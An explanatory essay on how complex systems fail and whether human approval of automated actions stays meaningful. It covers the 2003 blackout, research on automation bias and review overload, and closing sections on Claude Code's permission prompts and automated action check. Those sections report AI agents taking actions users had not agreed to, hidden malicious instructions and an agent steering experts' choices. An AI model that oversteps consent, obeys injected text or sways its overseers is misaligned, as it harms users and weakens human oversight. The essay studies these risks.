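Perrow also thought that no organization could distribute authority in the way a complex, tightly coupled system requires. Because the system is complex, the people closest to a problem should make the decisions, since they can investigate and improvise. But tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so control also has to be central and orders have to be obeyed immediately.

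Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others replied with studies of what they called high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a flexible chain of command. On a carrier's flight deck, decisions in routine work follow rank, but when the pace rises they pass to whoever knows most, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. If the researchers are right, an organization can change who decides as conditions change, which removes Perrow's dilemma.

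Neither side can easily prove its case. The high-reliability researchers chose organizations with good records, so they could not show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because a system that has not yet had a normal accident may still have one decades later. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of close calls with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, contains evidence for both sides because there were many incidents but none led to war.

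### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history had both of Perrow's properties, and investigators reconstructed much of it to the second. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes a grid that was initially in ordinary condition. The day was hot, but operators had handled higher demand before. At 15:05, the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible faults.

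By then, however, the people in charge of the grid could no longer see much of what was happening on it. MISO, which coordinated reliability in the region, used software to estimate the state of the grid and test what would happen if another part failed. Shortly after noon, the software produced a bad result. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. When staff noticed, the software failed again because a line in southern Ohio had gone out of service and nobody had updated the model. Losing that line had no significant electrical effect on the Cleveland area, but it kept MISO from seeing the danger there, which is the kind of interaction Perrow described.

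FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the local grid, lost a power station unit at 13:31 and imported more electricity to replace it. At 14:14 its control-room alarms stopped working. The alarm system had no alarm for its own failure, so the operators took the silence to mean that all was well.

Three major transmission lines then failed within 36 minutes. Each touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall:

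| Time | Line | Load at failure, as a share of its emergency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

Each failure pushed power onto the remaining lines. The second failure raised the load on the Star–South Canton line from 82% to 120% of its normal rating, which was still below its emergency limit. As in the fibre bundle, the remaining lines took up the load as expected, but some were weaker than the operators believed, and the same neglect had weakened all three.

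FirstEnergy's operators received plenty of warnings. A neighbouring utility, AEP, called at 14:32 to report that one end of the Star–South Canton line had briefly disconnected, but the operators had seen no alarm and did not pursue it. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called repeatedly about unstable voltage, and said at 15:42, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive."

At 15:35 AEP asked PJM, another reliability coordinator, to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power transfers to relieve the Star–South Canton line. Most such cuts were 25 to 50 megawatts, so the operators tried to confirm why this one was so large. The line failed while they were still discussing the request. Investigators later found that the cut would have made little difference.

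Load shedding, which here meant deliberately cutting off some customers, could have helped. Investigators simulated removing 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, about 7% to 15% of the area's load. They were unsure whether this would have saved the Star–South Canton line, because a tree had already compromised it, but they found that it would have kept the next major line, Sammis–Star, in service. FirstEnergy's dispatchers had the authority to shed load but did not use it because they did not know they were in an emergency.

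In the August 2003 blackout, load moved to smaller power lines and sixteen of them failed, as Kahl and Vasovski recount in *The August 2003 Blackout*. The Sammis–Star line followed at 16:05:57. Its loss closed the high-voltage route from eastern to northern Ohio and overloaded lines in neighbouring areas, according to EEPower's *DOE report says blackout was FirstEnergy's fault*. Shortly after 16:10, lines and power stations in Michigan and Ohio disconnected within seconds of one another, and at 16:10:45 the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. The interim investigation found that 263 power plants were lost, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

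The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, and some places in the United States had no power for four days. People could have acted during the first stage, which took an hour. During the last stage, which took a few minutes, automatic switches disconnected equipment too quickly for anyone to approve or refuse.

The Task Force concluded that the blackout "could have been prevented", and blamed poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, untrimmed trees and weak support from the regional coordinators. These findings support the high-reliability researchers, since trimming trees and checking alarms are ordinary good practice. But the decisive faults are easier to identify afterwards, and Perrow argued that operators cannot identify them at the time.

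### Do simple network models predict real blackouts?

Power engineers object that electricity divides among all the available routes according to the laws of physics, rather than following the shortest path or moving to the nearest neighbour when a line fails. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They removed up to ten nodes at a time from 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared measures based only on the map of connections with the size of the blackout in a simulation of power flows.

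One of the map-based measures was connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was 0.477 over all the simulations, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. For random failures, the correlation was only 0.21. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than 10% caused very large blackouts, because the measure leaves out the overloads that follow. The averages were more reliable than the individual predictions. For example, targeted attacks did more harm than random failures in both the map-based measures and the simulations.

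This result is strong evidence against using a map alone to predict a particular blackout. It is weaker evidence against Motter and Lai's model, which includes overloads, though with unrealistic routes. However, Hines and colleagues compared the map-based measures with another simplified simulation, not with records of real blackouts.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) challenged the models of interdependent networks more directly in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. They joined a model of the Polish power grid to a communication network and disabled 5% of the nodes. In a model that included only which nodes were connected, like that of Buldyrev and colleagues, every added connection between the networks made the system weaker. When they simulated power flows and let the control centre use the communication network to relieve overloaded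 lines, added connections made the system stronger, even when losing power could disable communication nodes.

The exception was a version in which a power node stopped as soon as its communication node failed. In that version, more connections meant more damage. Korkali and colleagues consider this design unrealistic for a power grid, because engineers deliberately avoid it. The result still explains the disagreement, because connections help when they carry information that can stop a cascade but do harm when they give a failure another way to spread. FirstEnergy's failed alarms deprived the operators of the help that the connection should have provided, but did not switch off any power lines.

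Korkali and colleagues also calculated the probability, over many random failures, that most of the grid stays connected. This probability changed more gradually in a model with power flows than in a simple model of contagion. A single cascade can still be sudden even if the probability of a cascade rises smoothly.

### What makes failure abrupt under any arrangement of authority

Similarity among the parts is one structural cause of abrupt failure. Suppose the strands' strengths are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of between 0 and 1. The average strength is still 0.5, but the bundle can now carry a load of 0.4 without losing a strand, compared with a maximum load of 0.25 before. At 0.41, however, it loses 5% of its strands, then another 11%, then 28%, and then all the rest, with no gradual decline beforehand to serve as a warning. A company that replaces an assortment of servers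 with identical copies may likewise gain capacity but lose that warning.

A local failure can also spread when the remaining parts lack the spare capacity to take on the failed part's load. If ten servers share work equally and each runs at 85% of capacity, losing one raises the others to 94%, and the service continues. If each runs at 95%, losing one raises the others to 106%, and if overloaded servers crash, all ten go down. Motter and Lai found that having enough spare capacity on average is not sufficient if a few parts carry most of the load. When parts depend on each other without a fallback, a local failure can suddenly become system-wide even without overload. If the failure spreads quickly, no one has time to intervene.

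If one of ten servers running at 95% of capacity fails and its work moves to the other nine, they crash too, whether each server decides for itself which requests to run or waits for permission. An authorizer could save the remaining nine only by refusing about 5% of the total work as soon as the first one fails.

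## Do people cope better with failure when automation only advises them?

People who approve or refuse a machine's actions need to understand the state of the system, which FirstEnergy's dispatchers did not in August 2003. Automation affects that understanding. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have compared operators whose automation acts for them with operators whose automation only informs or advises them. If requiring a person to authorize what a machine suggests softens failure, the operators who only receive advice should cope better when the automation breaks down.

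### How automation hides growing trouble

Many automatic controllers compensate for disturbances, which can hide a growing fault. Suppose a controller keeps a chemical tank at 80°C by adjusting a cooling valve that is normally 40% open. Dirt begins to clog the cooling pipes, and every hour the controller opens the valve another ten percentage points to remove the same amount of heat. The temperature stays at 80°C for six hours. By then the valve is fully open, and the tank heats up as the pipes clog further. The failure seems abrupt to an operator watching the thermometer, but the fault has grown at a steady rate, and an operator could have seen the trend in the valve's position within two hours.

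The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control in process industries can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting each change, so that trends "do not become apparent until they are beyond control".

David Woods calls the pattern decompensation, a word doctors use when, for example, a diseased heart keeps up the circulation until its reserve runs out. In Woods's account, compensation at first keeps performance normal while the reserve shrinks, and performance collapses once the reserve is gone. The best warning in the first phase is therefore how hard the system is working to compensate, for example how far the valve is open. Graceful extensibility, which Woods contrasts with brittleness, is the ability to find more capacity as the limit approaches. An operator who noticed the valve at 70% could slow the reaction or start a second pump, but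 there may be no time for either once the valve is fully open and the tank is heating up.

Because a computer whose performance declines gradually is hard to monitor, Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A system can degrade gracefully and still fail obviously. An overloaded search service that sends an error message to every customer it turns away loses performance gradually, and anyone can see that it is overloaded. The controller in the tank example masks the decline and then fails abruptly.

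### Taking over at the worst moment

When a controller reaches its limit, the operator has to take over a process that is already in trouble. Bainbridge pointed out that this requires more skill than usual, while operators who only monitor lose the skill they had. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with very few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. After long monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy control.

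Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has to act on minimal information.

People cannot solve this problem by watching constantly. Studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working, and FirstEnergy's operators did not notice when theirs did. Requiring operators to keep a log does not guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

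Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If engineers give a decision to a computer because it is faster and can take more factors into account than a person, no operator can verify that decision in real time, only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it relies on human judgement, which the engineers considered inadequate when they installed the computer.

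Her remedies depended on how fast a process can fail. If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. If the process can safely run for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. For failures in between, operators can gain time with thoroughly practised manual responses, but these require frequent training on a realistic simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice on the job.

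### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. According to Code7700's *Case Study China Airlines 006*, the flight was uneventful until the number 4 engine lost thrust while cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. The captain concentrated on the malfunction, relied on the autopilot and lost control of the aircraft.

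The airplane fell 32,000 feet, and the crew told air traffic controllers in Oakland, "We can't control the airplane." According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), a recording of the exchange showed how unexpected the plunge was. The crew regained control and landed safely in San Francisco, where 15 passengers and two cabin attendants needed emergency treatment.

In findings reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, the US National Transportation Safety Board said the probable causes were the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It listed "over-reliance on the autopilot after the loss of thrust" as a contributing factor. Losing an engine on one wing leaves the thrust uneven, which tends to turn and roll an aircraft. An autopilot can resist this only as far as its controls allow, just as the controller in the tank could open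 the valve only so far. A pilot busy with the engine may not notice how much correction the aircraft already needs.

The captain's disrupted body clock may also have contributed. The accident report mentioned it but did not name it as a cause, a decision Code7700 questions. A single accident cannot show how much the automation contributed, or whether a pilot flying by hand would have done better. To find out, researchers have to give different people different amounts of automation and then make it fail.

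### Where advice ends and action begins

Such experiments need a scale. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed one that divides a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over:

| Stage | What the machine does | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and filters data | Alerts staff to an abnormal symptom |
| Information analysis | Works out what the data mean | Offers a diagnosis |
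| Decision and action selection | Recommends or chooses an action | Recommends a treatment |
| Action implementation | Carries the action out | Runs the infusion pump |

Within each stage, automation can work at a higher or lower level. At a low level of the third stage, the machine offers a person several options. At higher levels it picks one and acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person objects. At the highest level it acts without asking. Researchers combine stage and level into a "degree of automation", which rises as the machine takes over later stages or works at a higher level within a stage.

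The machine first makes suggestions at the third stage and carries out actions at the fourth. Authorization has no stage of its own and depends on the level of automation. At some levels the machine needs the operator's approval to act, and at others it acts unless the operator objects. Both designs keep a person "in the loop", but if that person is distracted or absent, the first design blocks the action (it fails closed) and the second lets it proceed (it fails open).

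### The trade-off between good days and bad ones

Many human-factors researchers expect more automation to help while it works and to make matters worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, which combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

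The experiments measured different things, from the time taken to find a fault to the accuracy of a decision, so the team reduced each experiment to two rankings. They ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated, and again from worst to best performance, counting two versions as tied if their difference in performance was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

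| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what it will probably do next. The results fit the lumberjack effect, although the workload figure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and individual experiments varied widely. In Bush and colleagues' terms, borrowed from materials science, more automation makes the combined system of person and machine harder but less ductile. The correlations do not show how steep the drop is, because the experimenters compared performance with and without working automation and did not raise the pressure in small steps.

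The team then looked for the point on the scale where performance after a breakdown starts to suffer. They took the six experiments that compared automation of the first two stages, which inform the operator, with automation that also selects or carries out actions. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Their explanation is that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and that they lose this awareness when a machine chooses for them.

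The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured how well people performed by hand after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both. Rankings also ignore the size of an effect, so a correlation of −1 may reflect a small or a very large loss of performance.

If the boundary is real, it is one stage earlier than the claim about suggestion and authorization requires. A machine that recommends a treatment and leaves the doctor to prescribe it keeps the two roles separate, but it would still fall on the side where people cope worse with failure, along with a machine that runs the pump. The operators who cope better would be those who receive a diagnosis and choose the treatment themselves. Because the analysis groups recommending with executing, it cannot show how much a separate approval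 step helps.

### When the advice is wrong

In the experiments that produced the −0.34, the automation stopped working completely and people had to carry on alone. Advisory automation can also fail by giving bad advice while it keeps running, which is more dangerous in one respect because the operator gets no signal to take over.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested this with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated landing approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it. The experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilots were familiar with the type of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

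Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots performed worse than those who had no aid. Their performance suffered especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

The comparison with unaided pilots makes this result important. Bad advice led the pilots to do things that they would probably not have done without it, so its errors affected the flight even though the display could only advise. The advice would have done little harm if the pilots had treated it as one opinion among several and rejected it when it conflicted with the behaviour of the aircraft.

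Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation without noticing the mistake. Requiring a person's approval does not prevent errors of omission, because there is no proposed action to refuse, and it prevents errors of commission only if the person disagrees with the recommendation.

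Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The choice depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Suppose a command display raises performance by 10 points when the aid is right and lowers it by 40 when the aid is wrong, while a status display raises it by 8 and lowers it by 10. The command display is better on average only if the aid is right more than about 94% of the time. Above that level, an operator who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes might still choose the status display.

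### The dispute over real control rooms

Most participants in the pooled experiments were students who had just learned an artificial task. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the results apply to experienced professionals. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and these four show little sign of the trade-off. In one of them, air traffic controllers performed about equally well at every degree of automation, whether it worked or failed.

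Jamieson and Skraaning list the icing experiment among the four, but the only result they give for it is the benefit in routine performance. The meta-analysis has no figure for how those pilots performed when the automation failed, so neither its average nor their comparison includes the harm from wrong advice. That harm occurred among commercial pilots in a full-scope simulator, the kind of setting in which Jamieson and Skraaning say evidence is lacking.

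In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report their own main test. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station, either by hand or with one of three versions of a computerized procedure system. More automation did not significantly reduce workload or worsen performance during a failure, and situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

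Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their main objection was that a valve in the plant had failed, not the procedure system, so the crews had a working computer to help them deal with the fault. A better aid could well make that task easier, but this would not show what happens when the aid is missing or wrong. To test that, the experimenters would have had to switch the system off without warning or make it recommend the wrong step.

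This objection narrows the result, but the result is still useful. Many faults in a power station start in the plant itself, and designers need to know whether automated procedures leave crews less able to cope with them. The experiment suggests that they do not, at least while the procedures are correct. It cannot show whether a crew would recognize a bad recommendation.

The other objections concern measurement. Only eight crews took part, so a moderate decline in performance could have gone undetected. Every scenario involved a valve that stayed open, so crews would be less surprised after the first one. To test situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators after each scenario which plant measurements had been important. Wickens and colleagues argue that a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experimenters also did not measure routine performance,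 so they could not compare the gains during routine operation with the losses during failures.

The crews' own opinions supported the lumberjack effect. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a presentation of the pair's simulator studies, reports that operators said they had more out-of-the-loop problems with the more automated procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these opinions less weight than the lack of any effect on performance. Wickens and colleagues think they deserve more weight because the questions dealt directly with the disputed effect. Professionals may also notice the problem and work harder to compensate, which could keep performance level while reducing their spare capacity.

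In another of Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator studies, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance during a failure. In a further study, automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers identified 17 probable cases in which operators had lost track of the process, against 127 in which they had not. After experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), their reply to Wickens and colleagues, Jamieson and Skraaning kept their conclusion and again warned designers against relying on the model in complex workplaces.

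Neither side has shown what happens when licensed crews suddenly lose a highly automated procedure system or receive wrong instructions from it. The student experiments are reasonable evidence that people perform worse after losing extensive help than after losing less, but the size of the effect among trained professionals is unknown. The evidence about wrong advice is less open to Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism because the people misled by the advice were professional pilots.

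### When a suggestion works as a decision

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) comes closer to testing authorization itself. In its experiment, a computer located and identified targets for pilots. The pilot made the final decision to release the weapon under partial automation, while the computer made it under full automation. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. They also tracked more accurately with either kind of automation than when they did everything by hand. The researchers concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release.

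Keeping the final decision therefore seems to help people stay alert, even when a machine has done all the work before it. This is the best evidence here that authorization is valuable in itself. But a fast response on a monitoring task does not show that a pilot would have noticed a wrongly identified target. The computer supplied both the target and its identification, so a pilot with no other source of information would have had little reason to refuse.

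The same problem arises with AI tools that advise on decisions. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that such tools often end up automating decisions their designers meant only to support. The tool replaces the person's analysis, and the person risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. The argument is theoretical, but it agrees with the icing experiment, in which wrong advice made pilots fly worse even though they had full control of the aircraft.

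How much protection an approver gives depends largely on whether they have independent information. Suppose an AI system recommends treatments and is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. A doctor who examines each patient before reading the recommendation might catch four of the five errors, so one patient gets the wrong treatment. A doctor who reads only the system's own summary might catch one, and four patients get the wrong treatment. On an organization chart the two arrangements are identical, with a machine that suggests and a doctor who authorizes. In the second, most of the machine's errors take effect as if it had prescribed the treatments itself. (Approving many actions in a row may weaken the check further.)

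Bainbridge wrote that if an operator simply carries out a computer's instructions, the computer might as well operate the equipment directly, since a machine would do so more reliably. Operators who follow advice also react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking about the process. If people always obey an automated adviser, the system therefore makes the same errors as full automation and is also delayed by the human operator.

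One proposed remedy is transparency, which means showing the operator what the automation is doing and why. A set of slides hosted by NASA suggests that this might improve people's response to failures without giving up the benefits of automation. Bainbridge thought it would have a drawback, because the computer would have to make decisions by methods and at a speed that an operator could follow in detail, even if other methods were more efficient.

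Independent checking can also harm performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 report by Ephrath on an experiment in which a system performed worse with a computer's help than without it. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

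## What happens to human approval as the number of decisions grows?

A pilot who gets advice about ice makes one decision at a time, but a programmer who supervises AI agents may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, and more with every agent the company adds. If approval loses its value when there is too much to approve, a system that formally separates suggestion from authorization can still act as if every suggestion were already authorized.

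### The argument for a sudden change

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that approval breaks down abruptly. Their argument starts from two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and H is the number that a person can meaningfully verify in that time. Agents can raise G almost without limit because many can work in parallel, but H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. Romanchuk and Bondar count a change to a program as verified only if the reviewer understands what it does and how it might fail, so seeing that the automatic tests passed isn't enough.

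As long as G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand every decision. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, each decision gets less than the minimum time needed to understand it, and review becomes what Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual. The reviewer still signs, but regardless of what is in the change. They call the result a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision takes effect although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. This can happen even if everyone follows the procedure, and auditors cannot detect it from the records, because a considered approval and a reflexive one leave the same entry.

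Romanchuk and Bondar expect extra automatic tests to make the problem worse. A row of green ticks takes less time to read than the code, so busy reviewers rely on the ticks and gradually stop reading the code. They are concerned with who can answer for a decision, which is separate from how many errors get through. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer without tests catches 5. If new tests catch 8 and the reviewer, who now relies on the tests, misses the other 2, then 2 faulty changes get through instead of 5, but nobody has understood any of the changes.

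The argument predicts sudden failure because it assumes that each check needs a minimum time. If a check that is slightly too short is worth nothing, review must stop working at some volume. But Romanchuk and Bondar do not measure the minimum. They argue that a threshold must exist for any fixed H, that the threshold's value does not matter, and that their conclusion follows from the assumptions without empirical validation. Their introduction describes a more gradual failure, in which verification degrades as G passes H and stops working only when G is far greater than H.

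### One reviewer with 480 minutes

An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. A reviewer has 480 minutes a day, and a useful check takes six minutes and catches any dangerous action, so the reviewer can do 80 a day. One day 100 actions arrive. If the reviewer checks 80 properly and approves the other 20 unread, 80% of the actions still get a useful check. If the reviewer divides the time evenly, each action gets 4.8 minutes, and if a check shorter than six minutes is useless, the reviewer catches nothing.

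There may be no minimum at all. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model reviewers who check drafts produced by AI, and assume that each extra minute removes a fixed proportion of the remaining avoidable risk. The probability that an error survives r minutes of review is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr),

where p₀ is the probability with no review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review removes, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. The first minute is the most valuable, and a short check is worth less than a long one but never worthless. If p∞ is zero and κ is set so that six minutes catches 90% of errors, 4.8 minutes catches 84%.

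| Actions a day | Minutes each, if shared evenly | Caught: 80 full checks, rest unread | Caught: even shares, six-minute minimum | Caught: even shares, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6.0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 80% | 0% | 84% |
| 160 | 3.0 | 50% | 0% | 68% |
| 400 | 1.2 | 20% | 0% | 37% |

The catch rate drops abruptly only when each check needs a strict minimum of time and the reviewer shares time evenly among all actions. The 81st action of the day then pushes every check below the minimum, which makes them all useless. Without a minimum, sharing time evenly is sensible. At 100 actions a day, it catches 84% of errors, while fully checking only 80 of the actions, with a 90% catch rate on each, would catch 72%.

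Real checks probably include both kinds. A reviewer who stops a six-minute test after five minutes may learn nothing, but a reviewer needs only a second or two to notice that a command erases a whole disk.

Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition also allows a gradual decline, because it applies to one decision at a time. If a reviewer can properly check 80 actions a day, the share of actions in the responsibility vacuum is 20% when 100 arrive, 50% when 160 arrive and 80% when 400 arrive. They assume that the organization values speed over depth, which might push reviewers to skim everything, or equally to check what they can and approve the rest unread.

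When a reviewer instead sticks to 80 full checks a day, the decline is hard to see. If 5% of actions are dangerous, this reviewer catches four a day whether 80, 100 or 400 arrive. The number missed rises from none to one to 16, but a manager who counts only the catches still sees four a day. Naito (2026) argues more generally in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions respond to the errors they observe, while the number they miss grows with volume.

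Naito writes the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. When V × L exceeds C, some items go unreviewed or each gets less scrutiny. Hiring only delays the overload if the workload keeps compounding. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Less time therefore seems to make review more lenient, as the models predict, but this is not evidence of a point at which review stops working.

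### Reviewers who choose what to check

An experienced reviewer would glance at each item first and spend time on the ones that look risky. Bartolucci and Vivo work out the best way to do this. Let π be the reviewer's estimate, after a glance, of the probability that a draft contains an error, K the cost of an error that escapes, and θ the cost of the reviewer's time, which rises as the queue gets longer because everything else has to wait. The reviewer should examine a draft only if

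π > θ/(κK).

As the queue grows, θ rises and so does this threshold. More drafts pass unread, and reviewers spend less time on each one they check. In one worked example, risky drafts become more common, which adds to the queue, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a one-in-five chance of containing an error is checked under the original conditions but not under the busier ones. Reviewers therefore check less when there are more errors to find. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that even careful people would behave this way, since it is the rational response to a shortage of time.

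The threshold rises smoothly in this model, which also contains the kind of feedback loop that makes servers collapse. Errors that escape come back later as repair work for the same team. A congested team checks less, lets more errors through and so creates more work for itself, much as a slow server creates retries. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate long-run averages and use the least congested solution if there is more than one, so they leave open whether a team could get stuck in this state after a rush ends. Their model is theoretical, and they did not measure any reviewers.

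### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on how well people handle an AI agent's requests for approval. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.)

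Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a language model that reviews an agent's actions before they take effect. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed only six that testers had refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the automated check alone.

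Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

These two figures fit both a steady decline and a sudden drop at the thirtieth request. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over a session, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The number of earlier requests measures repetition rather than time pressure. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument predicts a collapse if 50 requests arrive in five minutes, but not if they are spread over an afternoon, which leaves plenty of time for each.

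The 17% is the more revealing figure because more than four in five testers approved a clearly dangerous command early in the session, before they had seen many requests. A long run of approvals was therefore not the main cause.

The testers may have been less careful than people are in real work, because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a deleted file. A programmer might take more care with a company's live database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful.

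Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because the article announced that the automated check would become the default for many customers. The company reports that teams using it complete about 25% more code changes. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests do not keep people safe, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check protects against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

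The automated check did somewhat less well on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a test on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

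Anthropic said at the time that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Its 89% figure therefore shows that the check beats the average tester but doesn't establish that it beats a careful expert.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result, but it is weaker evidence because a language model graded the harm and users chose which mode to work in, so those who preferred manual approval may have had riskier work.

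### Why people refuse plans but not commands

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

But the same agent sometimes presents a plan for a whole task, and Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users are evidently willing to refuse when they have an opinion. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and arrives while the user is thinking about the task, whereas a permission request typically interrupts other work and may show a line of code whose effect is hard to judge.

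The comparison does not measure vigilance directly, because people can also reject a plan when they simply prefer a different approach. A high rejection rate also does not prove that people judge independently. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the 50 professional analysts chose that option 86% of the time. This looks like the automation bias seen in pilots.

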